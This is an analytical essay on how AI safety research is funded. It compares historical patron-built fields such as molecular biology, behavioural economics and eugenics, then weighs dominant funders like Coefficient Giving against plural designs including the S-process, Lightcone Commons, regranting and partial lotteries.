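Some patrons have helped start a lasting field with much less money. One example is behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions differ from the perfectly rational ones assumed in standard economic theory. In the early 1980s Eric Wanner, of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, asked the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky how he could bring psychology and economics together. They told him he couldn't honestly spend a lot of money on such a project.

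Sloan began a small programme in 1984, and one of its first grants let the economist Richard Thaler spend a year working near Kahneman in Vancouver. Wanner continued the programme at the Russell Sage Foundation after becoming its president in 1986. The programme gave small research grants and paid for workshops and, from the 1990s, summer schools for young economists. Kahneman and Thaler both later won the Nobel prize in economics.

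The two foundations were the main backers of early attempts to organise the field, but universities paid most of its researchers. The field's central idea didn't come from the foundations either, since Kahneman and Tversky had published their theory of how people weigh gains and losses in 1979. The foundations' programme was small, but it still favoured one side, mostly supporting work in Kahneman and Tversky's style. An older tradition around Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and information, had a smaller place in the new field.

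Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders of bioethics, who included the Rockefeller, Kennedy and Russell Sage foundations and a federal agency, spent $10m to $20m on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did, and many of them used a textbook by scholars at an institute the Kennedy Foundation had funded.

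The historian Robert Baker attributes this success largely to American doctors, whose main association had left ethical questions to each doctor's judgement. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority over such questions, and bioethicists had much less influence. A small amount of money may have a large effect when no established group wants to do the work, which was roughly true of AI safety when Open Philanthropy began funding it.

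### Carnegie, Rockefeller and eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Its main American research centre, the Eugenics Record Office, opened in New York State in 1910. Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, gave it roughly half a million dollars over the next few years, and John D. Rockefeller gave smaller sums. The Carnegie Institution of Washington then took it over and funded it until 1939. These patrons supplied nearly all of the office's money, but the wider eugenics movement also had other funders.

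The office sent fieldworkers to collect family histories, often from hearsay, and treated poverty and "feeblemindedness" as inherited traits. Its staff used this material to campaign for limits on immigration and for compulsory sterilisation. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. In 1935, 25 years after the office began collecting the records, a committee of outside scientists told the Carnegie Institution that they were useless for studying human heredity.

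The Rockefeller Foundation funded German institutes where some scientists later served the Nazis' racial policies. In the mid-1920s it also had an American programme covering human genetics and "racial biology". Kohler explains that it dropped this programme in a 1928 reorganisation, partly because the subjects were controversial and partly because its new leaders didn't want programmes built around a single problem. By this account, the foundation abandoned an error mainly for administrative reasons, before the evidence required it to.

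Eugenics existed before these patrons funded it. Indiana passed a sterilisation law in 1907, before the office existed, and several European countries passed their own. The patrons gave eugenics a permanent staff and the appearance of sound science. Historians disagree about how completely Rockefeller gave it up, since Kay and others see some of its aims in Weaver's plans for a science of human behaviour. If they are right, Rockefeller's wish to improve humanity helped produce both the most admired and the most notorious of these fields.

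### What Open Philanthropy took from this history

Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 books for his study. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016 and partly because good sources were available. He concluded mainly that the obvious ways to build a field often work. A funder can pay for workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals, and people will usually take part. Open Philanthropy later funded much of this in AI safety.

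Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that had hardly grown, cryonics (freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines). Their supporters courted the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. He was very unsure whether this had slowed the two fields, because both ideas might be unworkable.

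He also found that neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and smaller government, grew through a few large funders, but that it promised to benefit rich people and big companies. He warned that its methods might not work for ideas without such natural backers. In AI safety, work that makes models more reliable has natural backers in AI companies and their shareholders, but a campaign to halt development has none.

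In 1980 the Scaife Foundation received a report by Michael Horowitz that attacked most of the legal work conservative donors were funding. The report circulated widely, and several foundations moved their money to different kinds of organisation. A small group of funders can evidently correct itself, at least when it is bluntly criticised. Teles concludes that successful patrons fund a range of efforts and learn from the results.

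Muehlhauser asked how fields grow, not whether their ideas are right. Eugenics in the 1920s was a success by the measures he lists, such as centres, fellowships and influence on the law.

Historians write about molecular biology because it triumphed and about eugenics because it was a disaster, but they write few books about fields that a patron left slightly better or worse. The famous cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often dominant patrons help or harm a field.

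A fairer sample would include every field a patron funded, regardless of how it turned out. Between 1929 and 1932, for instance, the Rockefeller Foundation spent $11.9m on the natural sciences. More than a quarter went to marine biology and oceanography, about a tenth to other biology, and the rest to eight other fields or to general purposes. Researchers could follow all ten fields for 30 years, along with similar fields that Rockefeller didn't fund, and compare the results.

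### How AI safety compares

With so few cases, chosen this way, a comparison can only suggest what to watch for.

| Field | Other funders | How quickly people could check results | Whether the patron left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Universities, then government and industry | Months or years, by experiment | Yes, once others were paying |
| Law and economics | Universities, companies, other foundations | Slowly, and partly a matter of values | Yes, in 2005, as its founder wished |
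| Malaria | Governments, but with much less at first | Several years, by clinical trial | No |
| Behavioural economics | Universities | Months, by cheap experiments | Sloan did, and Russell Sage continued |
| Eugenics | A few other rich donors | Decades | Yes, after an outside review |
| AI safety | Companies, governments and smaller donors | Weeks for today's models, unknown for future ones | Only from some areas, in 2024 |

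In the availability of other funders, AI safety most resembles malaria research. Coefficient provided about 72% of AI safety's philanthropic money in 2025. As Kochi complained about malaria research, the people best qualified to judge a project often receive money from the same source. AI safety researchers at independent nonprofits are more exposed than most of the scientists in these cases, because they have no university salary to rely on if the patron loses interest.

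The comparison with eugenics is most useful for thinking about how research gets checked. The Eugenics Record Office could expand for decades because it collected data that nobody could easily test. AI safety researchers can at least repeat one another's experiments on today's models, though not yet on far more capable ones. New models arrive every few months, so researchers have more chances than eugenicists had to discover that a method has stopped working, if someone funds the testing.

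Weaver planned Rockefeller's move from molecular biology to agriculture as government and industry began to fund biology on a larger scale. Olin's departure was harder on law and economics. Robert Litan told Fortune in *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) that the movement had lost its funding and momentum, though his own employer, the Kauffman Foundation, was about to back a new version of it. Olin had eased the loss with parting gifts, including one that Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* describes as Olin's last to the school, and the professors it had helped to establish kept their jobs.

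Few AI safety organisations have endowments or tenured staff, so a sudden exit by Good Ventures would probably do more damage than Olin's did. Companies and governments could take over some of the work, as they did in molecular biology, but they would be less likely to pay for research that criticises them.

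## The case for a few expert funders

Coefficient's AI grantmakers increasingly work the way Warren Weaver did at the Rockefeller Foundation. The main argument for having only a few funders is that planning a field well is hard.

### Scarce judgement

Grantmakers do more than read applications. Coefficient Giving says they also renew past grants, pushing the best grantees to expand, and find founders for organisations that nobody has proposed. They can change ordinary applications a lot before approving them, for example by suggesting a larger budget or an extra hire, or by making half the money depend on milestones. One former Coefficient grantmaker guessed that a third of the job was unrelated to particular grants, such as introducing people to each other and writing strategy memos.

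Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30m in the first year. It says that when it hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient has a decade of experience and private information about how its grantees have done. If only a few dozen people can do this work, dividing them among many organisations might leave each one with too few staff to know the field.

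The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been a recommender for SFF, doubted that the work was so difficult. SFF's part-timers investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas his new staff would spend much of their time looking for gaps and founders, and that this takes far more time and knowledge.

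This is a reasonable answer, but it only supports concentrating the creation of new organisations in a few expert teams. Part-timers could still handle many of the applications. Focusing on new organisations can also mean missing good proposals. Coefficient closed its call for AI governance proposals to free staff for this work, so people with their own ideas about governance lost one way to apply. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be ones it "wouldn't have known to solicit".

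Slow feedback also limits how much grantmakers can learn from experience. They soon learn whether a grantee hired good people and finished its project, but may wait years to learn whether the work made AI safer. NIH reviewers, who have some success in predicting results, can at least check their predictions against papers and citations. AI safety grantmakers have probably become better at recognising capable people than at choosing the right research agenda. It is therefore safer to rely on a few expert funders to judge founders than to decide which approaches the field should drop.

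### Backing an unpopular bet

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, proposed *hits-based giving*, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. A $1m grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths prevents as many deaths on average as one that is certain to prevent 500. But a committee tends to prefer the second, because all its members can defend it. Karnofsky therefore wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. In the long term, he wanted the person who knew most about a cause to largely determine its grants.

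*Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's updated version of the essay, gives the example of David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins and had struggled to attract steady funding for it. Coefficient began making large grants to the laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Coefficient also lists disappointments, including research on using gene drives (a way to spread an altered gene through a wild population) to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

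None of the successes Coefficient describes in detail is in AI safety, and it doesn't say what share of its grants have been hits. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study of this in December 2016. Without that figure, a few successes can't show that hits-based giving works, since a funder with hundreds of grants would probably have some successes under any method.

Even if Karnofsky is right about committees, his argument doesn't favour having few funders. Suppose each grantmaker has a 20% chance of liking an unusual but excellent idea. These are the chances that the idea gets money if the grantmakers judge it independently:

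- One grantmaker decides alone: 20%.
- Five grantmakers take a majority vote: 6%.
- Five grantmakers have separate budgets: 67%.

Someone seeking funding for an idea should prefer one decision-maker to a committee, but would do much better with five funders who can each approve it alone. Karnofsky seems to have agreed, writing that he was more optimistic about a world where individuals pursued ideas that excited them than one where everyone had to reach consensus first.

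### Double funding and planning

When a field has several funders, two may pay for the same thing, or each may wait for the other to pay. A funder that supports most of the field can avoid both problems and look for what is missing. Coefficient Giving compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and incident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors and deposit insurance. It wants Project Tailwind to supply similar institutions for AI. Small funders that each chose the best application they received might never build them.

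Double funding is fairly easy to prevent, however. In one case, Open Philanthropy had already approved a grant when another funder gave the same person a smaller sum, so Open Philanthropy paid only the difference. Lightcone Commons splits the cost between funders automatically.

Some duplication is also useful. SaferAI, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, already rates AI companies, but Coefficient's list of missing projects includes a credible scorecard of them. A second scorecard would add to the total cost, but it could reveal mistakes in the first, especially if the two had different donors.

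A dominant funder may not see the whole field either. Muehlhauser wrote that his team can't look into every grantee's new needs every few months. He added that some good groups still need money because they want support from other donors, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's. Coefficient can't fill that gap itself, even though it can identify it.

### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection to having many funders is that some projects do harm. A supposed safety project might make AI more capable, for example, or publish details that help an attacker. If any funder can pay for such a project alone, it will go ahead whenever the most optimistic funder favors it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this produces too many harmful projects even when every funder means well.

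Suppose each funder has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project. If *N* funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 10%, that chance rises from 10% with one funder to 65% with ten.

Having many funders also makes it more likely that a good project finds a backer. This table shows how needing a second backer affects a good project's chances if each funder has a 50% chance of approving it.

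| Number of funders | Harmful project, one backer enough | Harmful project, two needed | Good project, one backer enough | Good project, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | 50% | – |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 97% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Five funders with a second-backer rule pay for fewer harmful projects than one funder does (8% against 10%) and more good ones (81% against 50%). With 50 funders, the rule hardly reduces the number of harmful projects funded, because an applicant can almost always find two optimistic funders. A majority vote would stop nearly all the harmful projects, but with ten funders it would also reduce a good project's chance of being funded to 38%.

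Sharing information can help even more. If the funders' errors follow a bell curve and three funders average their estimates before deciding, the chance of approving the harmful project falls from 27% to about 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 6%. (Funders who share an outlook are less likely to produce a lone optimist in the first place. In the extreme case, ten funders with identical opinions would approve the project 10% of the time, like a single funder.)

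Jack Lewars relies on this difference between a handful of funders and hundreds. He expects new AI wealth to create fewer than fifteen funders of Coefficient's size, and thinks that a few who compare notes would hardly be acting unilaterally. He argues that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI would say the grant was such a mistake.

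Lewars also claims that none of the remedies in the original paper involves a single decision-maker, but Bostrom and colleagues do consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. In their model, it works nearly as well as a much more complicated method. But they point out that it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own biases, and that people are unlikely to accept it. Letting the richest donor decide has the same problems.

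### Comparing notes in practice

Funders may find it hard to share what they know. *Select examples of adverse selection*, by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes projects that a central funder rejected, many of which others later funded. In one case, colleagues couldn't tell how a project differed from research that makes AI more capable. In others, the fund had credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some donors said they had funded a project because they were confident that the fund would support it anyway, but in several cases the fund had already rejected it.

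The fund usually couldn't publish its reasons. Some were confidential, writing them up took time, and applicants might stay away if they thought a rejection would be held against them later. *Discussion about AI safety funding (FB transcript)* includes a proposal for a trusted third party that would know about every rejection and answer cautious funders' questions. That would keep the information private, but it wouldn't restrain a donor who didn't ask.

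Too much sharing creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues note that when any one person can block a project, the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. If every funder defers to the first refusal it hears about, a good project needs to convince all of them. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker describes a case of excessive caution. Another funder paid for a project while the grantmaker was looking into minor concerns about the applicant, and none of the concerns turned out to matter.

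In 2026, according to Manifund, SFF tried asking a panel of nine outside organisations for a formal second opinion on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel was advisory, though some early messages wrongly described it as able to veto grants. The head of the company that runs SFF's rounds later said that the year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some grants the evaluators recommended had not gone through. The panel included FAR.AI, which Tallinn's fund supports, so the panel's advice wasn't fully independent of the donor.

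The right amount of caution depends on how bad the worst projects are. Someone from Manifund compared two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, so funding all of them yields a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, for a net loss of 1,000. He thought AI safety looked more like the first. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a broader case from history, citing people such as Harriet Tubman who did great good by acting without general consent. But someone replied that new technology may allow mistakes nobody can undo, and a few past successes are poor evidence about those.

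### Whether the money would have come anyway

Defenders of Moskovitz and Tuna can also say that without them the field would have had less money and no more donors. Few others wanted to fund AI safety in 2015. Tuna told Stanford PACS that there was "really no infrastructure for donors like us", and that she and Moskovitz had always meant Coefficient Giving's research for other donors too. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $200m from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes, more than double the amount in 2024.

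However, Oliver Habryka claims that Open Philanthropy discouraged him from building a way for other donors to give. A dominant funder can also deter donors unintentionally. Karnofsky advised funders to hesitate over anything that looks like a good fit for another funder, because that funder will probably pay for it or has already turned it down for good reasons. A donor who followed this advice in AI safety might decide that Coefficient was already funding the projects worth funding.

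Large foundations can also take in money from other donors. In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of setting up his own. This gave the foundation much more money without creating a second funder of similar size.

Coefficient's grants would have reduced the field's total funding, though, only if each dollar had deterred more than a dollar from other funders. In 2025, other funders gave about $157m and Coefficient gave about $409m. If every two dollars from Coefficient had deterred one dollar from others, the others would have given about $362m without it. The field would then have had more funders of similar size, but over a third less money.

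Nobody has measured how much giving Coefficient's dominance has deterred, but Good Ventures' withdrawal from some fields in 2024 offers a weak test. If its presence had been keeping other donors away, they should have arrived when it left. They did for digital minds, but not for much of the animal work. Good Ventures therefore probably added a lot of money overall, even if it deterred some donors.

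The counterfactual argument is a good defence of what Moskovitz and Tuna did in 2015, but a much weaker reason for a new donor to give through Coefficient Giving in 2027, since that donor's money already exists. Coefficient says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It has an interest in attracting these donors, but the claim also implies that relying on one main donor leaves some of the best work unfunded.

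### From tens of millions to billions

When the field spent tens of millions of dollars a year, one small team could know most of the people in it, and a second team would have been expensive relative to the field's budget. Suppose a grantmaking organisation costs $5m a year to run, not counting the staff who investigate grants. That is 10% of annual spending in a $50m field but 0.1% in a $5bn one.

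The advantage of a single expert team also shrinks as the team grows. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. If each grantmaker directed between $30m and $100m a year, a $5bn field would need 50 to 170 of them. No one person could follow all their grants closely, so separate teams would make most of the decisions anyway. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. If he is right, money that could go to new funders might instead wait at Coefficient to be spent.

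Planning becomes more valuable as the field grows because there is more to coordinate, but funders can publish lists of gaps without all working for the same organisation. The scarcity of good judgement remains a strong argument for having few funders if new ones hire grantmakers away from Coefficient, but the argument weakens if they train new grantmakers or recruit from other fields.

Growth doesn't weaken the unilateralist's curse, which depends on how many people can act alone. A field with $5bn a year could support twelve funders as large as Coefficient's AI programme was in 2025. If each judged independently and could act alone, the harmful project from the table would get money 72% of the time. A rule requiring three backers would reduce this to 11%, about the same as with a single funder. The excellent but unusual idea that only a fifth of grantmakers like would then have a 44% chance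 of being funded. That is less than half its chance without the rule, but more than twice the 20% it would have with a single funder.

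## Choosing a more plural way to fund

Donors can make funding more plural without new money by sharing decisions about grants among more people. Some funding designs share only the cost or only the advice. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5m to a public fund run by Longview, but Longview's own grantmakers chose the recipients. SFF, by contrast, has one main donor and a dozen people who recommend grants.

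This table lists what each design spreads and which of the four ways of influence (selection, anticipation, exit and framing) it might reduce.

| Design | What it spreads | What it might reduce |
|---|---|---|
| New large grantmaker with its own donor | Money and decisions | All four, if its staff think differently |
| S-process with one donor | Decisions, subject to the donor's veto | Selection |
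| Lightcone Commons | Decisions, and money if new donors join | Selection, exit |
| Regranting | Decisions | Selection, anticipation |
| Public pooled fund | Money | Exit |
| Partial lottery | Decisions, by leaving some to chance | Selection |
| Outside reviewers without a vote | Advice | Selection, slightly |
| Written criteria and published reasons | Neither money nor decisions, but outsiders can check them | Selection, framing |
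| Government programmes | Money and decisions | Selection, exit, framing |

### Two Coefficients, or one twice as big

In 2026 Jack Lewars asked his readers whether they would prefer one Coefficient Giving at twice its current size or two at its current size. He would choose two, because a second large grantmaker could decide close calls differently and fund groups that the first can't or won't support. He also doubts that one organisation can handle every size of grant well, since a $100m grant and a $100,000 grant need different checks and deadlines.

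On Manifund's figures for 2026, another $1bn a year for Coefficient would lower the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.0. The same $1bn given through a new grantmaker would raise it to 3.8.

Lewars also argues that the existing grantmakers can't grow fast enough. GiveWell and Coefficient together directed about $1.4bn in 2025, for all causes. His rule of thumb is that a grantmaker can at most double its giving in a year, which would take the two to about $2.8bn after one year and less than $6bn after two. Ransohoff's forecast for the new AI wealth is $37bn a year. The Gates Foundation took roughly 25 years to reach its current annual payout.

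But new grantmakers have to grow too, so Lewars recommends expanding funds that already give more than $10m a year. If his rule also applied to these funds, AISTOF would need nearly five years to grow from $40m to $1bn. Donors who expect very powerful AI before then might reasonably prefer to give some of their money through Coefficient now, and Lewars doesn't want Coefficient to shrink.

He accepts that new organisations might poach staff from the old ones, or hire people who think like them. Two grantmakers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as reliable as 1.3 independent ones, and reducing the correlation to 0.1 raises that figure to 1.8. Two like-minded grantmakers would still protect a grantee if one of them lost its donor, but they might well reject the same proposals.

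Lewars proposes recruiting more widely. He points out that about 260,000 aid professionals recently lost their jobs. Most of them presumably know little about AI, so a new grantmaker would need to pair them with people who do. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe similarly proposed that the existing funders keep advertising until they had hired at least ten experienced political advocates and ten grantmakers from mainstream foundations.

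### The S-process with two evaluators

SFF's method lets evaluators direct money without persuading one another. Suppose a donor has $400,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs half. The applicants are an interpretability laboratory, a policy group and a theorist. Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with its first $100,000 and with its second.

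| Applicant | Ana: first, second $100,000 | Ben: first, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8 | 6, 5 |
| Policy group | 9, 6 | 4, 3 |
| Theorist | 0, 0 | 8, 3 |

They take turns giving $100,000 to whichever applicant they think would use it best:

1. Ana gives to the laboratory (10).
2. Ben gives to the theorist (8).
3. The laboratory now has its first $100,000, so Ana values the next $100,000 there at 8. She values the policy group's first $100,000 at 9 and gives to the policy group.
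4. Ben values another $100,000 at 5 for the laboratory and 3 for each of the others, so he gives to the laboratory.

The laboratory gets $200,000 and the others get $100,000 each. If the donor had averaged the two evaluators' numbers, the laboratory and the policy group would have got $200,000 each and the theorist would have got nothing. Turn-taking also prevents Ana from changing the result by multiplying all her numbers by ten, which would let her dominate an average.

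In a real round, a donor who trusted Ana more than Ben could let her direct more of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also describes using approval voting to decide which topics the evaluators should discuss first.

An evaluator can try to cheat. If Ben expects Ana to pay for the laboratory, he can pretend not to value it and save his money for the theorist. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part in four SFF rounds, thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. He still judges the process positively overall in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

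Mowshowitz reports that SFF's grant process was under a lot of strain in 2026. Evaluators were supposed to review more than 200 applications in 30 hours, or about nine minutes each. He sometimes spent several times as long and still felt short of time. Someone with nine minutes will probably rely on reputation or on what colleagues say, which weakens the main advantage of having many evaluators. After his first round, in 2021, Mowshowitz wrote that effective altruists' reputations, relationships and framings had strongly influenced the grants, although SFF isn't an effective altruist organisation and he isn't an effective altruist.

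SFF also tries to bring in other donors. An applicant can take some of its grant as a pledge to match outside donations, and the algorithm gives applicants a boost for doing so. SFF lists match rates of 0.5, 1 and 3 as examples. At a rate of 0.5, a group has to raise $2 elsewhere to claim each $1 of the pledge. This encourages independence, but it favours groups that are good at fundraising.

### Lightcone Commons and the split bill

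Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka runs, opens the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Under the rules in his launch post, funders rank projects, evaluators or both by priority (Habryka, 2026).

Suppose one funder has $9m, another has $1m, and both want to pay for a $1m project. If they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, the larger funder pays $900,000 and the smaller pays $100,000. The smaller funder, which might otherwise have spent its whole budget on that project, then has $900,000 left for projects that the larger funder doesn't like.

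When only one funder wants to support something, that funder pays the full cost. If the larger funder wants a project to get only $100,000 and the smaller wants it to get $150,000, they split the first $100,000, with the larger paying $90,000 and the smaller paying $10,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Funders on Lightcone Commons decide separately, whereas members of an ordinary pooled fund make one decision together. In nuclear security, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a consortium chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them $5.4m. An applicant rejected by such a consortium may lose several possible funders at once. On Lightcone Commons, an applicant needs only one willing funder, and no funder can block another's grant. This helps unusual projects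 but doesn't protect against the unilateralist's curse.

The expected funders of the first round were Jaan Tallinn ($10m, if others gave as much), Dustin Moskovitz (about $5m), two anonymous donors (at least $3m and $2m), the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (about $2m each), and two other people ($300,000 between them). These sums give an effective number of four funders, though most of the money from named funders would come from donors who were already funding AI safety.

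The first round's grants had been settled by November 2026, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. The round was probably larger than planned. Habryka had expected $15m to $25m, but in November Manifund estimated that the platform would give $45m in total in 2026, and the second round isn't due until January. The number of recipients that Coefficient and SFF hadn't already funded would be a better test of the round's plurality than its size.

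Funders pay fees on top of their grants, 2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform. An evaluator who directs $3m in grants earns $60,000, which should attract good people. But evaluators earn more if funders like their recommendations, so the fee could discourage them from backing projects that funders would find strange. Funders would reduce that pressure by following evaluators already known for unusual opinions.

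The evaluators don't yet look very varied. The seven whom Habryka had confirmed for the first round included Mowshowitz and Habryka himself, along with the head of the Long-Term Future Fund and both a co-founder and the president of MIRI. Habryka chooses the evaluators unless a funder brings one, so a donor who wants other views can bring someone from outside the field.

Lightcone Commons has dealt with some of SFF's problems. Staff sort the applications first, and evaluators can ignore those outside their subjects. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks applicants to complete only four sections, and evaluators may publish their rankings afterwards. The rounds are still slow for anyone short of money, since an applicant who just misses a deadline could wait five months. Funders can therefore give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000,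 the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget.

### Regranting and open platforms

Regranting spreads decisions further, because each regrantor can act alone. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, totalling $5.1m and averaging about $15,000 each. Between spring 2025 and mid-2026 the regrantors spent $2.0m, about half a per cent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

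Some of these grants would be hard to imagine from a large foundation. One regrantor put $97,000 into a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. Three others gave $80,000 for research on "acausal" interactions, in which AI systems take account of one another without communicating. Regrantors also gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000, and two of them mentioned that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders.

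However, the eight largest projects received more than half of the $2.0m, and at least two regrantors funded seven of them. Forethought received the most, $365,000 from five regrantors, all in February 2026. The regrantors may have independently reached the same view, or they may have followed one another, since Manifund publishes every grant and usually the reasons for it. Coefficient and Longview were already recommending Forethought to donors, so this money did little to support work that other funders had overlooked.

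Regranting is cheap and quick, but most regrantors have other jobs and small budgets. Applicants have less reason than under most of these designs to shape their work around what they think funders want, because they need to interest only one of 22 people and may not know which. A donor could require a second regrantor's approval for projects with obvious risks.

Manifund has also tried quadratic funding, in which a matching pool rewards projects with many supporters. A project's share of the pool depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the result is 100², or 10,000, compared with 10², or 100, if one person gives $100. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes how two participants with $600 between them backed a wide range of projects, partly because of the match. They thought the signal of support mattered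 more than an extra $10. Quadratic funding gives small donors influence over a large donor's money, but it is a poor way to support research that few people understand or like.

### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery leaves only some decisions to chance. Suppose a funder can afford 20 of 100 proposals. Its reviewers reject 50 as unsound or dangerous, fund the 10 they like best, and draw another 10 at random from the remaining 40. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrower version, drawing lots only between proposals that its reviewers can't rank against each other.

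New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award Explorer Grants, which are for unconventional health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% didn't. Only 40% would accept one for other kinds of grant. Winners were more enthusiastic than losers. Most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their proposals.

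This last finding is disappointing, because one reason to want a lottery is to reduce the time spent on applications. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a one-year fellowship that attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they could use up more research time than the fellowship supports. A lottery saves that time only if the funder also asks applicants for less information, and a short form like Lightcone Commons' can save it without a lottery.

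The New Zealand survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether the lottery produced better research. A lottery makes that easier to study, because the winners are chosen at random from the proposals in the draw. With ten winners a round, several AI safety funders would have to combine their results for years to learn much.

A lottery would suit small grants best. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme, which is open to all kinds of projects, funded 42 of 654 applications. The organisers turned down some good ideas because they couldn't study them in enough depth to feel comfortable. Funding a few of these at random would cost little, but a project that nobody has studied might be harmful. AI safety funders should therefore screen for harm before the draw, even if they do little other checking.

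### Scores and published reasons

Green-Lowe would model written criteria on a scoring system for homelessness grants that he helped run for five years in about 30 US counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, up to three for getting its clients health insurance and up to two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that needed judgement, and everybody could see the final scores.

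An AI safety funder could give each proposal two scores out of ten, one for the applicants' record and one for the importance of the problem. If an established group gets 9 and 5 and a newcomer gets 2 and 10, the group wins 14 to 12. If importance counts double, the newcomer wins 22 to 19. When funders judge proposals without writing down scores, they and others may not notice how they weighted the two.

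Funders haven't gone this far. Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but said it assessed them "holistically". A Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they would prevent, each being a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to make accurately and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses.

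The main objection is still that scores reward what is easy to count, such as meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe would add points for the quality of the meetings and let a grantmaker overrule the total after explaining why in writing. That works reasonably well for lobbying or training courses, but less well for conceptual research, where experts may disagree about what good work looks like and adding more factors won't settle the disagreement.

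Scoring can also narrow a field if every applicant writes to the same criteria. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10m from an initiative of ten philanthropies for work led by the communities that AI affects, and it publishes one set of criteria. This saves applicants from guessing what funders want, but it gives the ten philanthropies a common definition of good work. Large AI safety funders would do better to each publish their own criteria than to agree on one list.

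Publishing reasons after the decision is easier and has a longer record in this field. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) gave reasons for $923,150 of grants. The fund kept doing this as it grew. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 327 grants over 16 months, although 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on theirs. The fund typically took 29 days to answer applicants in that period, so publishing reasons needn't make a funder slow. But explanations of approved grants reveal little about what a funder misses. Publishing a few anonymised rejections, with the applicants' consent, would be more useful.

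Green-Lowe estimated that half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance would come to at least $600,000 a year, enough to pay a couple of full-time staff to work on criteria and communication. That seems affordable, though a grantmaker short of experts may not want to assign even two of them to this work.

### Governments and universities

Public programmes can fund people the philanthropists have overlooked, and they don't depend on one family's fortune. UK AISI's 60 alignment projects include one at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing an AI system that tracks how trustworthy its information is and whose reasoning is easier to inspect. But government funders answer to ministers, and a new minister may have other priorities.

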